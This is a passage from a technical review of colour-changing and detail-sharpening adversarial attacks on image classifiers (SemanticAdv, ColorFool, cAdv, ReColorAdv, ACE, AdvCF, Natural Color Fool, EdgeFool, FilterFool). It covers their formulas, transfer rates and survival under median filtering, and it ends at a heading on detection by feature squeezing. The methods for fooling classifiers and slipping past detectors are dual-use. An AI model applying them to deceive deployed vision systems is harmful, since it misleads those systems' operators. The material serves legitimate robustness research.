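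Xu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee success against an attacker who adapts. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger settings of existing attacks could get past the joint detector with little visible distortion. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), credits feature squeezing with detecting the older attacks only when the attacker is unaware of the defence.

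## Attacks that change colour, 2018–2022

A median filter leaves an even tint in place, so recolouring whole areas of a picture avoids the main weakness of sparse-pixel attacks. Hosseini and Poovendran expected such images to get past defences that work by removing noise. The attacker then has to choose colours that people will accept, such as green for a car but not for a face. The seven attacks described here differ mainly in how they choose those colours.

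### SemanticAdv: one shift for the whole picture

Fazlija and colleagues call Hosseini and Poovendran's 2018 method the first unrestricted attack based on colour. Other papers refer to it as SemanticAdv, SemAdv or SAE. (A later attack that edits faces is also called SemanticAdv.) It converts the image to HSV, with each channel running from 0 to 1, draws one number δ_H and one number δ_S, and adds them to the hue and saturation of every pixel:

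$$x_H^*=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x_S^*=\mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,0,1),\qquad x_V^*=x_V.$$

Hue values wrap around, while saturation values are limited to the range 0 to 1. Hosseini and Poovendran also considered shifting each pixel by a different random amount, but that produces visible noise.

The attack needs only the classifier's label. It makes up to 1,000 trials and stops at the first misclassification. Any hue shift is allowed on every trial, even one halfway around the colour wheel. The saturation shift on trial i, counting from 0, lies between −i/1,000 and i/1,000, so the first trial changes only hue, and large changes of saturation become possible only if the earlier trials fail.

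A pixel with red, green and blue values (200, 100, 50) is an orange close to some skin tones, with a hue of 20 degrees. Rotating the hue half a turn, to 200 degrees, changes the pixel to (50, 150, 200), a clear blue. Its HSV value stays at 200, but its lightness in Lab rises from about 54 to about 59.

The typical fault is wrong colour across the whole picture, including skin, grass and sky. Raising saturation can also spoil grey areas. The pixels (152, 150, 150) and (150, 150, 152) look the same, but their hues are 0 and 240 degrees. If saturation rises by 0.3 and hue doesn't change, they become roughly (152, 104, 104) and (104, 104, 152), a dull red and a dull blue. A grey road with a little colour noise could become blotchy.

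On CIFAR-10, SemanticAdv cut the accuracy of a VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%, and the first trial fooled the network on more than 14% of images. A network that other researchers had trained to resist small pixel changes was only slightly more accurate under the attack, at 8.4%. Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%, so a network can learn to rely less on colour. Hosseini and Poovendran still expected such a network to be vulnerable to other kinds of alteration.

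The search varies only two numbers, so it has little control over which wrong label it gets. On CIFAR-10, it produced a chosen label in 35.4% of attempts. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) tried the same on ImageNet in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, and the rate was 1.2%. They also considered the images unrealistic, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran had described theirs as natural-looking. The earlier images were 32 by 32 pixels, and strange colours are probably easier to overlook at that size.

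### ColorFool: rules for different regions

Shamsabadi and colleagues kept the random search but first ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 150 kinds of region. They chose people, vegetation, sky and water as the regions where an odd colour would attract attention. Their attack, ColorFool, lets everything else, such as walls and curtains, take any colour.

The attack works in Lab and leaves L unchanged. On trial n of at most N, it changes a pixel as follows:

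$$(L,\;a,\;b)\;\rightarrow\;\left(L,\;a+\tfrac{n}{N}r_a,\;b+\tfrac{n}{N}r_b\right).$$

The random numbers r_a and r_b are the same for all pixels in a region, and their range depends on what the region contains:

| Region | Allowed change |
|---|---|
| People | None |
| Vegetation | a may end up anywhere on the green side, b anywhere on the yellow side |
| Sky and water | a may end up anywhere on the green side, b anywhere on the blue side |
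| Everything else | r_a and r_b may each be anything from −127 to 128 |

Suppose the a values of a lawn run from −40 to −10. Then r_a can be as low as −88, which takes the greenest pixel to −128, or as high as 10, which takes the least green pixel to 0. The factor n/N keeps early changes small. If N is 1,000, then on the hundredth trial a draw of 80 moves the colour by 8. The attack stops as soon as the label changes, so it alters the picture only mildly if the classifier is easy to fool.

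The ranges are crude and allow a vivid green sky, because green with a trace of blue falls within the permitted quarter of the colour plane. They are also based on the assumption that skies start out blue. In an orange sunset with *a* values from 20 to 40, r_a can be no higher than −40, so each trial pushes the sky away from a colour that people would accept. Pixels can also become lighter or darker even though L is fixed, because many combinations of L, *a* and *b* have no red-green-blue equivalent and are clipped to the valid range.

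*Natural Color Fool* criticises the list of sensitive regions for being based on intuition. No rule protects a banana or a golden retriever, for example, although most people know what colour those should be. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, noticed unrealistic colours on such objects. They also saw marks where the segmentation network had misplaced a boundary, since this error can leave part of an object in its old colour and part in a new one.

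Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested a version called ColorFool-r, which drops the colour rules for the sensitive regions. They judged both its colours and SemanticAdv's unrealistic.

### cAdv: recolouring through a network

Bhattad and colleagues handed the choice of plausible colours to a colourisation network, which adds colour to black-and-white photographs. The one they used also accepts hints, meaning the colours of a few pixels and a mask that marks where those pixels are. Their attack, cAdv, reduces a photograph to its L channel and has the network colour it again, while searching for hints that will make the result fool a classifier:

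$$M^*,X_{ab}^*=\arg\min_{M,\,X_{ab}}J\big(F(C(X_L,X_{ab},M)),\,t\big).$$

C is the colourisation network, X_L the lightness channel, X_ab the hints, M the mask and F the classifier. J is low when the classifier is confident in t, the wrong label that the attacker wants. The search follows gradients through both networks, so cAdv is a white-box attack. It goes through four steps:

1. Smooth the a and b channels of the original and sort its pixels into eight clusters of similar colour.
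2. Use the colourisation network's output to measure how uncertain the colour of each pixel is, and average this over each cluster. A road is nearly always grey, so its uncertainty is low, whereas an umbrella could be any colour.
3. Take 50 hints from the true colours of the k least uncertain clusters.
4. Adjust the hints and mask until the classifier returns the target label and its confidence settles.

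The setting k controls how much of the original colouring the attack keeps. With k = 1, the hints come only from the most predictable cluster, while with k = 8 they come from the whole picture and the colours stay closer to the original. Bhattad and colleagues preferred k = 4. Using more hints also keeps the colours closer to the original up to a point, but with 500 hints the attack often produced unrealistic colours, because it had to match every hint and still fool the classifier.

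Altering the colourisation network itself instead of the hints made the attack easier, but the colours stopped looking real and tended to resemble those of the target label. When the target was a golf cart, a green tint spread over the picture, presumably because photographs of golf carts contain a lot of grass. When the target was a tench, a fish, a grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled the image a tench, even though the car on the road was still obvious. Classifiers apparently associate certain colours with certain labels strongly enough to override the shape of the object.

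The usual fault of cAdv is a patch of colour with no matching change in lightness. In most photographs, colour and lightness change together at the edge of an object, so a pink area that fades out in the middle of a white wall looks like a stain. *Adversarial Color Enhancement* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) also uses the word "stain", and points out that the colourisation network can produce only images of 224 by 224 pixels.

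### ReColorAdv: a function from colour to colour

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, observed that people tolerate larger changes if all pixels of one colour change in the same way. Their attack, ReColorAdv, searches for a single function that maps each colour to a new one, and applies it to the whole image. Pixels that have the same colour in the original still have the same colour afterwards, so shading and object outlines largely survive.

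The attack stores f as a grid of points in colour space. In CIELUV, the relative of Lab that Laidlaw and Feizi preferred, the grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points, or 16,384. For a colour between grid points, f takes a weighted average of the eight surrounding ones. In one dimension, if f raises a lightness of 40 by 4 and a lightness of 50 by 2, it raises a lightness of 45 by 3. The attack then uses gradients to solve

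$$\min_f\;\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f,x)+\lambda\sum_{j,k\ \text{neighbours}}\big\|(f(g_j)-g_j)-(f(g_k)-g_k)\big\|_2,$$

where the first term falls as the classifier comes closer to a mistake. The second term penalises f for moving neighbouring grid colours g_j and g_k in different directions, so that if greens get lighter, yellowish greens do too. A separate limit ε caps how far any colour can move in each channel.

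Because of that cap, calling ReColorAdv unrestricted is debatable. Laidlaw and Feizi also ran it in red-green-blue space with a cap of 0.1, so no pixel value can change by more than about 25 out of 255. That is an L-infinity limit, about three times the limit of 8 that L-infinity attacks commonly use. Later papers still group ReColorAdv with the unrestricted attacks because its changes look like those the other attacks make.

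The colour space affects the faults. In one example, the red-green-blue version left bright green patches that the CIELUV version did not. Laidlaw and Feizi also found that too fine a grid along the lightness axis could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. They used a coarser grid on that axis so that f would treat different shades of one colour more alike. In later tests with a looser cap, Zhao and colleagues said ReColorAdv's images looked like faded pictures.

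ReColorAdv changes lightness as well as colour, and can succeed through its lightness changes alone. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network that converted every CIFAR-10 picture to greyscale before classifying it. Its accuracy was 88.3% on unaltered pictures and 4.1% under attack, compared with 92.2% and 3.0% for the same network working in colour.

### Colour curves: Adversarial Color Enhancement and AdvCF

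Photo-editing programs let a user bend a curve that maps the old values of a colour channel to new ones. Adversarial Color Enhancement, or ACE, bends such curves until the classifier makes a mistake. It divides the range of pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, into K equal pieces, and gives each piece a parameter θ that sets how steeply the curve rises there. A value x in piece k becomes

$$F_\theta(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\theta_i+\big(Kx-(k-1)\big)\,\theta_k,\qquad 0\le\theta_i\le 1,\quad \sum_i\theta_i=1.$$

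When every θ equals 1/K, the curve is a straight diagonal and the image stays the same. With K = 4 and parameters of 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20, a value of 51 (0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1) becomes 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, or 61. A value of 153 (0.6) becomes 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.62, or 158. If only the blue channel gets this curve, dark greys take on a bluish cast. Since the parameters are never negative and add up to 1, the curve never falls, and black and white stay the same.

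To keep the colours plausible, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty, λΣ(θᵢ − 1/K)², that grows as the curve departs from the diagonal. They chose K = 64 and λ = 5. Without the penalty, the attack succeeded more often, but some pictures had unrealistic colours.

Even with the penalty, ACE uses no information about what the picture shows. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a cat lies on a blanket, and a curve that gives the blanket a believable new colour may give the cat an unbelievable one. They got a more realistic picture by segmenting the image, fitting separate curves to the cat and the blanket, and penalising changes to the cat more heavily.

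Their successor attack, AdvCF, replaces the penalty with fixed limits. Each θ must stay between 1/K and ε/K, and the formula divides by the sum of the parameters so that the curve still ends at 1. No stretch of the curve can then be more than ε times as steep as another, and none can be flat. Zhao and colleagues introduced the limits to study how success depends on the size of the colour change. As they raised ε, the attack fooled its target classifier more often and the recolouring became more obvious. They chose an ε of 16 as a compromise. AdvCF's colours are more even than those of cAdv or ReColorAdv, and its typical fault is an unnatural colour on a familiar object.

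AdvCF can also imitate a particular style. Zhao and colleagues added a term that pulls the result towards a version of the photograph made with an Instagram filter. The classifier's accuracy was 95.1% on the originals, 86.2% after the Nashville filter alone, and 8.7% on AdvCF images in the same style. The filter itself therefore caused little of the drop, and viewers could mistake the attack for a familiar style.

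### Natural Color Fool: palettes from real scenes

*Natural Color Fool* (2022) takes its colours from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled every region. For each of 150 kinds of region it stores 20 typical colour distributions, so there are 20 ways for a mountain to look and 20 for a car. The attacker needs no access to the target classifier and works on a substitute, hoping that the images will transfer. The attack has six steps:

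1. Segment the image and draw one stored distribution at random for each kind of region in it.
2. Combine these into one target distribution, giving each region a weight equal to its share of the picture.
3. Compute a 3 × 3 matrix T that gives the image approximately the target's colours, and apply it to every pixel in Lab.
4. Repeat this for 50 random draws and keep the one that does most to mislead the substitute classifier.
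5. Fine-tune T in 15 gradient steps, changing each entry by at most 0.2.
6. Run steps 4 and 5 ten times and keep the best result.

The colour change in step 3 is

$$x'=T(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H,\qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^{\top}=\Sigma_H,$$

where μ_x and μ_H are the average colours of the image and the target. The covariance matrices Σ_x and Σ_H describe how widely the colours spread around those averages and how the three channels vary together. With a single channel, T would be the ratio of the two standard deviations. If lightness had an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the original, and 60 and 15 in the target, T would be 1.5 and a pixel with a lightness of 40 would become 60 + 1.5 × (40 − 50) = 45.

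Although the attack chooses colours by region, it applies the same matrix to the whole picture. A small boat on a large lake has almost no influence on the target distribution, so its new colour depends mostly on the palette drawn for the water and may not suit a boat. Faces can also get unsuitable colours, because the attack does not protect them. Since the attack draws each region's palette separately at random, it can also pair the sky of one time of day with the grass of another. The developers judged their own images very natural despite the large changes.

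### Comparing the seven attacks

| Attack | Where the change applies | How the attack finds it | What keeps the colours plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Same shift everywhere | Random search | Small saturation shifts come first |
| ColorFool | Different shifts by region | Random search | Colour rules for four kinds of region; small shifts come first |
| cAdv | Varies from place to place | Gradients | A colourisation network with hints from the original |
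| ReColorAdv | Same colour function everywhere | Gradients | A cap on each colour's movement and a smoothness penalty |
| ACE | Same curves everywhere | Gradients | A penalty for bending the curves |
| AdvCF | Same curves everywhere | Gradients | Limits on the steepness of the curves |
| Natural Color Fool | Same matrix everywhere | Random draws, then gradients | Colours from real photographs |

A colour change applied to the whole image can look like the result of different lighting or a camera setting, and it creates no new edges. However, it recolours a face along with the wall behind it. Changing regions separately avoids recolouring the face but can leave visible seams and stains.

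Random search doesn't need access to the classifier's parameters, but it works poorly when there are many values to choose. Zhao and colleagues tested ACE with colour curves chosen at random instead of with gradients. The random version got worse as K increased, while the gradient version improved. In the same study, ColorFool fooled the network Inception-v3 on 64.6% of images after 1,000 trials and on only 65.4% after 1,500. ACE reached 93.2% with at most 500 gradient steps.

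### Large colour changes and transferability

An attacker who cannot examine the target classifier depends on transfer. SemanticAdv, the crudest of the seven attacks, transferred very well. Shamsabadi and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures to fool one network and then tested them on others. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each network, with SparseFool for comparison.

| Attack | Made for ResNet-50, tested on ResNet-50 | Made for ResNet-50, tested on ResNet-18 | Made for ResNet-50, tested on AlexNet | Made for AlexNet, tested on ResNet-50 |
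|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 98.7 | 16.7 | 17.6 | 6.2 |
| SemanticAdv | 88.9 | 54.0 | 76.9 | 35.9 |
| ColorFool-r | 94.8 | 36.2 | 60.8 | 10.4 |
| ColorFool | 91.7 | 34.8 | 59.2 | 11.4 |

SemanticAdv was the least successful of the four against the network it attacked directly, but the most successful against every other network. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to its large colour changes across the whole picture, which alter the regions that classifiers use most and those where people notice odd colours. They suggest that restricted attacks transfer poorly because they overfit to one classifier's parameters, while random colour changes do not.

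Protecting sensitive regions cannot be the main reason for ColorFool's lower transfer rates, however. ColorFool-r, which lacks this protection, transferred to AlexNet only 1.6 percentage points more often than ColorFool, still 16 points behind SemanticAdv. A likelier reason is when each attack stops. ColorFool's colour changes start close to zero and grow, so it tends to stop just after the first classifier's label changes, and another classifier may still label such a borderline image correctly. SemanticAdv can change the hue drastically on its first trial, and so go further than is needed to fool the first classifier.

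This would also help explain why images made for AlexNet rarely fooled ResNet-50. AlexNet is a much weaker classifier, so a small change is often enough to fool it, and the attack stops early.

SemanticAdv's lead may be partly due to how Shamsabadi and colleagues reimplemented it. Their formula draws both shifts from the range 0 to 1 and leaves out the original method's gradual widening of the saturation range. If their code did the same, saturation could only go up, and the pictures would be more garish than the original's.

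Tests that change the settings of a single attack are better evidence than comparisons between attacks. Zhao and colleagues ran ReColorAdv against Inception-v3 with a cap of 16 out of 255 and then 51. The share of images that also fooled AlexNet rose from 9.8% to 31.2%, and the share that fooled ResNet-50 from 4.5% to 15.6%. They also increased the optimiser's step size, so the looser cap may not account for the whole gain. These rates are lower than those in the table partly because the study counted only images that both classifiers had originally given the same label.

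The results for cAdv are less regular. The share of images that fooled a ResNet-152 was 12.1% with hints from one cluster, 17.4% with two, 14.1% with four and 6.5% with all eight. Hints from more clusters hold the colours closer to the original, and Bhattad and colleagues report that transfer falls as clusters are added, but only the eight-cluster version transferred clearly less well than the others.

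Pixel distance is a poor guide to which attacks transfer best. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, cAdv fooled AlexNet about as often as ReColorAdv with the looser cap (30.1% against 31.2%), although its L2 distance from the originals was less than half as large. ACE fooled AlexNet more often than either, at 41.1%, with an L2 distance between theirs. The kind of colour change evidently matters as well. If classifiers trained on the same photographs learn similar links between colours and labels, as the golf cart and tench examples suggest, a modest tint of the right colour could mislead several of them.

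*Natural Color Fool* separates the effect of new colours from that of fine-tuning. The researchers made images to fool Inception-v3 and tested them on ResNet-50, which misclassified 7.5% of the unaltered pictures. Fine-tuning the original colours alone raised the error rate to 14.2%. Choosing the most misleading of 50 random recolourings, without fine-tuning, raised it to 33.0%, and the complete attack raised it to 47.7%. Most of the transfer between models therefore came from large colour changes.

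Those colours came from photographs of real scenes, so a large change need not look absurd. In another of the paper's tests, 72.1% of Natural Color Fool's images made for ResNet-18 also fooled VGG-19, compared with 46.9% for SemanticAdv, which has no model of what things normally look like.

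## Attacks that smooth an image and strengthen its detail, 2019–2022

EdgeFool, which Shamsabadi and colleagues released in 2019 and presented at a signal-processing conference in 2020, makes an image's texture more pronounced without changing its colours. This avoids the odd colours of the recolouring attacks, and the result may pass for a photograph that someone sharpened on purpose. EdgeFool's successor, FilterFool, can imitate several kinds of photo filter.

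The final image in EdgeFool is sharper than the original. The attack smooths a copy of the image only to identify its fine detail.

### Separating detail from the base

Photo-editing tools often smooth an image I to get a base I_s, then subtract the base from the original to get a layer of detail, I_d = I − I_s. If a blade of grass has a lightness of 62 and the smoothed lawn has 60 at that point, the detail there is 2. The tool can then strengthen the detail and add it back to the base.

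The smoothing has to keep the outlines of objects sharp. Suppose a dark wall with a lightness of 40 meets a bright window with a lightness of 80. An ordinary blur might give 50 and 70 on the two sides of the boundary, leaving −10 and +10 as detail. Doubling the detail and adding it back to the blurred image gives 30 and 90, which creates a dark line and a bright line along the edge. *Edge-Preserving Decompositions for Multi-Scale Tone and Detail Manipulation*, by Farbman, Fattal and colleagues, attributes these halos to blurred edges. A filter that makes edges too sharp causes a different fault, a thin strip where the brightness changes in the wrong direction. According to Farbman and colleagues, no filter can avoid both faults everywhere, because no one can tell for certain which edges to preserve.

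EdgeFool is modelled on a filter called L0 smoothing. Here L0 counts the places where neighbouring pixels differ, not the pixels an attacker changed. The filter produces an image close to the original but with few such places, so faint texture disappears while strong outlines stay.

### EdgeFool's network and two-part loss

If the attack used the filter's own output as the base, it would produce the same sharpened picture every time, whether or not that picture fooled the classifier. EdgeFool therefore trains a small neural network to produce a base that differs slightly from the filter's. It works as follows:

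1. Apply the L0 filter to the original image I to get a target base, I_g.
2. Run the network on I to get its own base, I_s.
3. Subtract I_s from I to get the detail.
4. Convert to Lab, strengthen the detail in the lightness channel, put back the original a and b channels, and convert to red, green and blue.
5. Run the classifier on the result and compute the loss.
6. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss and return to step 2. Stop once the classifier's label has changed and the smoothing error is below 0.0005.

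The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\|I_s-I_g\|^2+\Big(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i\Big).$$

The smoothing loss, on the left, measures how far the network's base is from the filter's. In the adversarial loss, on the right, z stands for the classifier's raw scores for the altered image and y for the original label. This part is positive while the original label has the highest score and negative once another label scores higher. Shamsabadi and colleagues set the weight α to 10. EdgeFool is a white-box attack because its training uses the classifier's gradients.

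The network has about 32,000 weights, roughly a fifth of the 150,528 values in each image it alters. Some of its layers combine pixels up to 32 places apart, so each pixel of the base can depend on an area of 129 by 129 pixels. The stopping rule depends on a single image, so training is in effect a separate search for each image.

### How much the detail grows

In step 4, the new lightness is the sum of a base term and a detail term:

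$$\dot I^{L}=\Big[v_1+100\,f\Big(\frac{I_s^{L}-v_1}{100},\,v_2\Big)\Big]+100\,f\Big(\frac{I_d^{L}}{100},\,v_3\Big),\qquad f(a,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-ab}}-\frac12.$$

The function f is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero and levels off at −0.5 and 0.5. The constant v₁, set to 56, is the midpoint of the base curve. The constants v₂ and v₃ set the steepness of the two curves, and Shamsabadi and colleagues used 1 for the base and 15 for the detail. A lightness detail of 2 gives a detail term of 100 × f(0.02, 15) = 100 × (1/(1 + e^−0.3) − 0.5), or about 7.4.

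| Detail before | Detail after | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 7.4 | 3.7 times |
| 5 | 17.9 | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 31.8 | 3.2 times |
| 20 | 45.3 | 2.3 times |
| 40 | 49.8 | 1.2 times |

Faint texture therefore grows the most in proportion, and no detail can exceed 50. This suits grass, fur and brickwork, but the formula also makes camera noise in a clear sky nearly four times as strong, because that noise is faint detail too. Stronger texture can push a pixel past the maximum lightness of 100. A pixel with a base of 60 and a detail of 20 would reach about 105 and turn white.

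The formula also enlarges the departures from the L0 filter's base that the attack uses to mislead the classifier. For a pixel with a lightness of 62, the filter might give a base of 60, leaving a detail of 2, which grows to 7.4. If the base term leaves the base unchanged, the new lightness is 60 + 7.4 = 67.4. If the network returns 59 instead, the detail is 3, which grows to 11.1, and the new lightness is 70.1. An error of 1 in the base therefore changes the final pixel by 2.7. If the smoothing loss is an average over pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the stopping threshold allows a typical error of about 6 on the scale of 0 to 255, which gives the attack some room to alter the base.

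This example assumes that the base keeps its contrast, but the published formula, with a steepness of 1, would reduce that contrast to about a quarter. A base of 20 becomes 47 and a base of 80 becomes 62, so a dark wall and a bright window would end up as similar shades of grey. That doesn't fit Shamsabadi and colleagues' description of the images as having enhanced detail and natural colours.

The most likely explanation is that the formula omits a rescaling step. Farbman and colleagues had used a formula of the same form for photo editing, and they specify that the S-curve is "appropriately shifted and normalized". If the curve is rescaled so that an input of 0.5 gives 0.5, a base of 20 stays at about 20 and a base of 80 at about 80. Rescaling changes the detail term by only 0.1%, so the values in the table hold with or without it.

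Colours can look different even when the a and b channels are unchanged. Farbman and colleagues' tool also adjusted only lightness, and they found that strong adjustments noticeably changed the perceived colour. Shamsabadi and colleagues judged from examples that EdgeFool's colours looked natural, and left a formal test with viewers for later.

### FilterFool: imitating a chosen filter

Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, extended the method to other filters and published the final version in 2022. FilterFool can imitate four of them:

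- Non-linear detail enhancement strengthens detail with the S-curve from EdgeFool.
- Linear detail enhancement multiplies the detail by a fixed number α and adds it to the image.
- Log transformation spreads out the dark values and squeezes the bright ones together.
- Gamma correction raises each value, on a scale of 0 to 1, to the power 1/γ. With γ = 0.5 it squares the value, so a mid-grey of 128 becomes 64 and the picture darkens. A γ above 1 brightens it.

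FilterFool's network does not produce a smooth base. It produces the change δ that the attack will add to the original image, and the training compares this with δ_e, the change that the ordinary filter makes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Str}}=\|\delta-\delta_e\|^2+\eta\,\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(\delta,\delta_e)\big).$$

Squared error alone can leave blemishes in areas without texture, so Shamsabadi and colleagues added the structural similarity index with a weight η of 0.01. EdgeFool limits the error in an intermediate image and then enlarges that error, whereas FilterFool limits the error in the final image.

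Training stops when the classifier misclassifies the image and this structure loss falls below a threshold, or after 3,000 rounds. The thresholds are 0.0005 for gamma correction, 0.003 for log transformation and 0.04 for detail enhancement, so the detail-enhanced images can differ most from the output of the filter they imitate.

### Aiming for a different kind of label

ImageNet has labels for 130 breeds of dog, so an attack can succeed by making a classifier mistake one breed for another. When Shamsabadi and colleagues ran EdgeFool against ResNet-50 on 390 pictures of dogs, the network labelled 351 of them as another breed. People may also recognise a dog but get its breed wrong, so such errors are weaker evidence that the classifier's output differs from what people see.

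FilterFool sorts the 1,000 labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds, devices and vehicles, and aims for a label outside the original group. With s for that group, its adversarial loss is

$$\sum_{i\in s}\max(z_i,0)-\max_{i\notin s}z_i.$$

Suppose a picture of an Irish setter scores 12 for "Irish setter", 9 for "golden retriever" and 3 for "mower", and every other label scores zero or less. FilterFool's loss is 12 + 9 − 3 = 18. If the attack only swaps the two dogs' scores, EdgeFool's adversarial loss drops from 3 to −3, but FilterFool's stays at 18. FilterFool's loss falls only when the dogs' combined score falls or the top score from another group rises. Examples in the smartcameras *FilterFool* code repository include a macaw that the classifier labels an Irish setter.

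EdgeFool changed ResNet-50's label on 98.1% of 3,000 ImageNet pictures, but changed it to a label from a different group on only 37.4% of the pictures. FilterFool with non-linear detail enhancement changed the label to one from a different group on every picture. ResNet-50 ranked the correct label in its top five for 90.6% of the unaltered pictures, 84.0% of EdgeFool's images and 2.6% of FilterFool's.

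### Ordinary filters also cause errors

Ordinary photo filters can change a classifier's label even when no attack is intended. On ResNet-50, ordinary log transformation changed the label of 6% of the pictures, and ordinary non-linear detail enhancement changed 29%. FilterFool's versions of the same two filters changed the label of 100%. Stronger ordinary filters changed more labels than the first two, with 39% for gamma correction at γ = 5 and 51% for linear detail enhancement at α = 5.

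The 29% also affects how to interpret EdgeFool's transferability, because the ordinary filter used the same settings as EdgeFool. The table shows the percentage of pictures on which ResNet-50 changed its label when the attacker had targeted a different network.

| Kind of filter | Ordinary filter, no attack | Attack | Made for ResNet-18 | Made for AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear detail | 29 | EdgeFool | 27.8 | 27.2 |
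| Non-linear detail | 29 | FilterFool | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| Log transformation | 6 | FilterFool | 14.6 | 15.4 |

EdgeFool's images fooled ResNet-50 no more often than plain sharpening did. Its search for an adversarial base worked on the network it was run against but seems to have added nothing that transferred to ResNet-50. FilterFool raised the fooling rate of plain detail enhancement by three or four percentage points and that of log transformation by eight or nine.

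EdgeFool's images transferred better from ResNet-50 to AlexNet, fooling it 51.2% of the time, but this may be partly because AlexNet is a weaker classifier, which ordinary sharpening probably also fools more often. FilterFool also transferred better with stronger filters, much as the recolouring attacks did with larger colour changes. Part of its gain over EdgeFool may come from the grouped labels, because a version without them transferred less well.

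### Similarity to an ordinarily filtered image

FilterFool's images closely resemble those from the filters it imitates, with an average SSIM between 0.97 and 0.99, depending on the filter and the classifier. Two versions of one photograph share most of their content, so they can be expected to score high. Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore also compared the changes alone, and those averages were between 0.96 and 1.00.

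Even these scores are less independent than they appear, because the training rewarded a high SSIM between the changes. Shamsabadi and colleagues' formula also computes averages and variances over the whole image instead of in small windows, so a blemish in one corner would hardly lower the score.

They also tested the resemblance with 33 people. For each filter, they ranked FilterFool's 3,000 outputs by SSIM, divided them into low, middle and high groups, and drew five at random from each, so the 15 images included some of the poorer imitations. The filter strengths were mild, with γ = 0.5 for gamma correction and α = 1 for linear detail enhancement.

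Participants saw the original photograph with two filtered versions, one from FilterFool and one from the ordinary filter. After seven seconds, they had to say whether the two filtered versions differed. On average, 83.41% of answers were "no", with a standard deviation of 9.83 points.

If everyone judged all 60 pairs, they reported a difference in about 330 of the 1,980 answers. Some of these may have been guesses. The paper doesn't mention any control pairs of identical images, which would have shown how often people report a difference where none exists. It also gives one average for all four filters, although a small deviation may be harder to spot in a darkened picture than in one with exaggerated texture.

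The result concerns similarity to an ordinarily filtered image, not to the unaltered original. With γ = 0.5 a picture becomes plainly darker, and a participant could notice this and still correctly answer that the two dark versions look alike. Participants also did not judge whether the pictures looked real. The panel's answers support the claim that FilterFool passes for a familiar filter, which is enough to deceive viewers who would not question a filtered photograph.

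### Robustness to filtering

A median filter should remove more of a sharpened texture than of a recolouring, because sharpened texture has high spatial frequencies. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still worked after filtering, but not whether they could be detected. The table gives the percentage of images that still fooled ResNet-50 after median filters of three sizes, rounding to eight levels per colour channel, or JPEG compression at quality 50.

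| Attack | Median 2×2 | Median 3×3 | Median 5×5 | Eight colour levels | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 18.0 | 22.6 | 37.2 | 38.6 | 31.2 |
| DeepFool | 30.4 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 37.1 | 37.7 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 50.9 | 46.5 | 46.2 | 52.7 | 40.2 |
| EdgeFool | 39.7 | 43.3 | 49.0 | 56.0 | 51.2 |
| FilterFool, log | 43.7 | 42.8 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 33.0 |
| FilterFool, non-linear detail | 47.4 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 66.7 | 54.1 |
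| FilterFool, gamma (γ = 0.5) | 51.4 | 49.7 | 55.8 | 45.4 | 41.8 |
| FilterFool, linear detail (α = 1) | 53.9 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 41.3 |
| ColorFool | 54.6 | 62.2 | 74.0 | 65.4 | 60.7 |
| SemanticAdv | 65.2 | 69.7 | 78.3 | 70.1 | 66.2 |

SparseFool's percentage doubles as the window grows from 2×2 to 5×5. A larger window should remove isolated pixels at least as well as a small one, so the extra errors probably come from the filter damaging the picture. That damage must also account for part of every other percentage in the 5×5 column. SparseFool's 37.2% is a rough guide to how much, and FilterFool's versions exceed that figure by only 13 to 20 points.

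Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that attacks based on an image's content, such as recolouring and sharpening, are more robust than restricted attacks. The results for the two recolouring attacks support this, but those for the detail-enhancing attacks are mixed. The Basic Iterative Method, a restricted attack, survived the 2×2 filter more often than EdgeFool or FilterFool with non-linear detail, and about as often as FilterFool with gamma correction.

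FilterFool with non-linear detail beat EdgeFool in all five columns, although both imitate the same kind of sharpening. This may be because FilterFool groups labels and pushes down the correct label's whole group. EdgeFool often leaves the correct label in second or third place, where a small change can restore it to first.

The log version of FilterFool shows that filtering can remove more than sharpened texture. Log transformation changes brightness smoothly, and a median filter leaves such changes almost intact. However, an ordinary log filter fooled ResNet-50 only 6% of the time, so most of this version's success must come from its small departures from that filter. The 2×2 median filter undid the attack on more than half of the images, and JPEG compression undid it on two thirds.

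The attacks were much more successful against AlexNet. Between 80% and 90% of the FilterFool images made for that network still fooled it after the 2×2 filter, compared with 58.5% of EdgeFool's and 86.9% of SemanticAdv's.

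## Which attacks the filters detected, 2019–2021

In the 2019 EdgeFool and ColorFool papers, Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested whether feature squeezing, a detector, would flag their adversarial images. About 5% of unaltered images exceed the thresholds they used.

### EdgeFool's detection table

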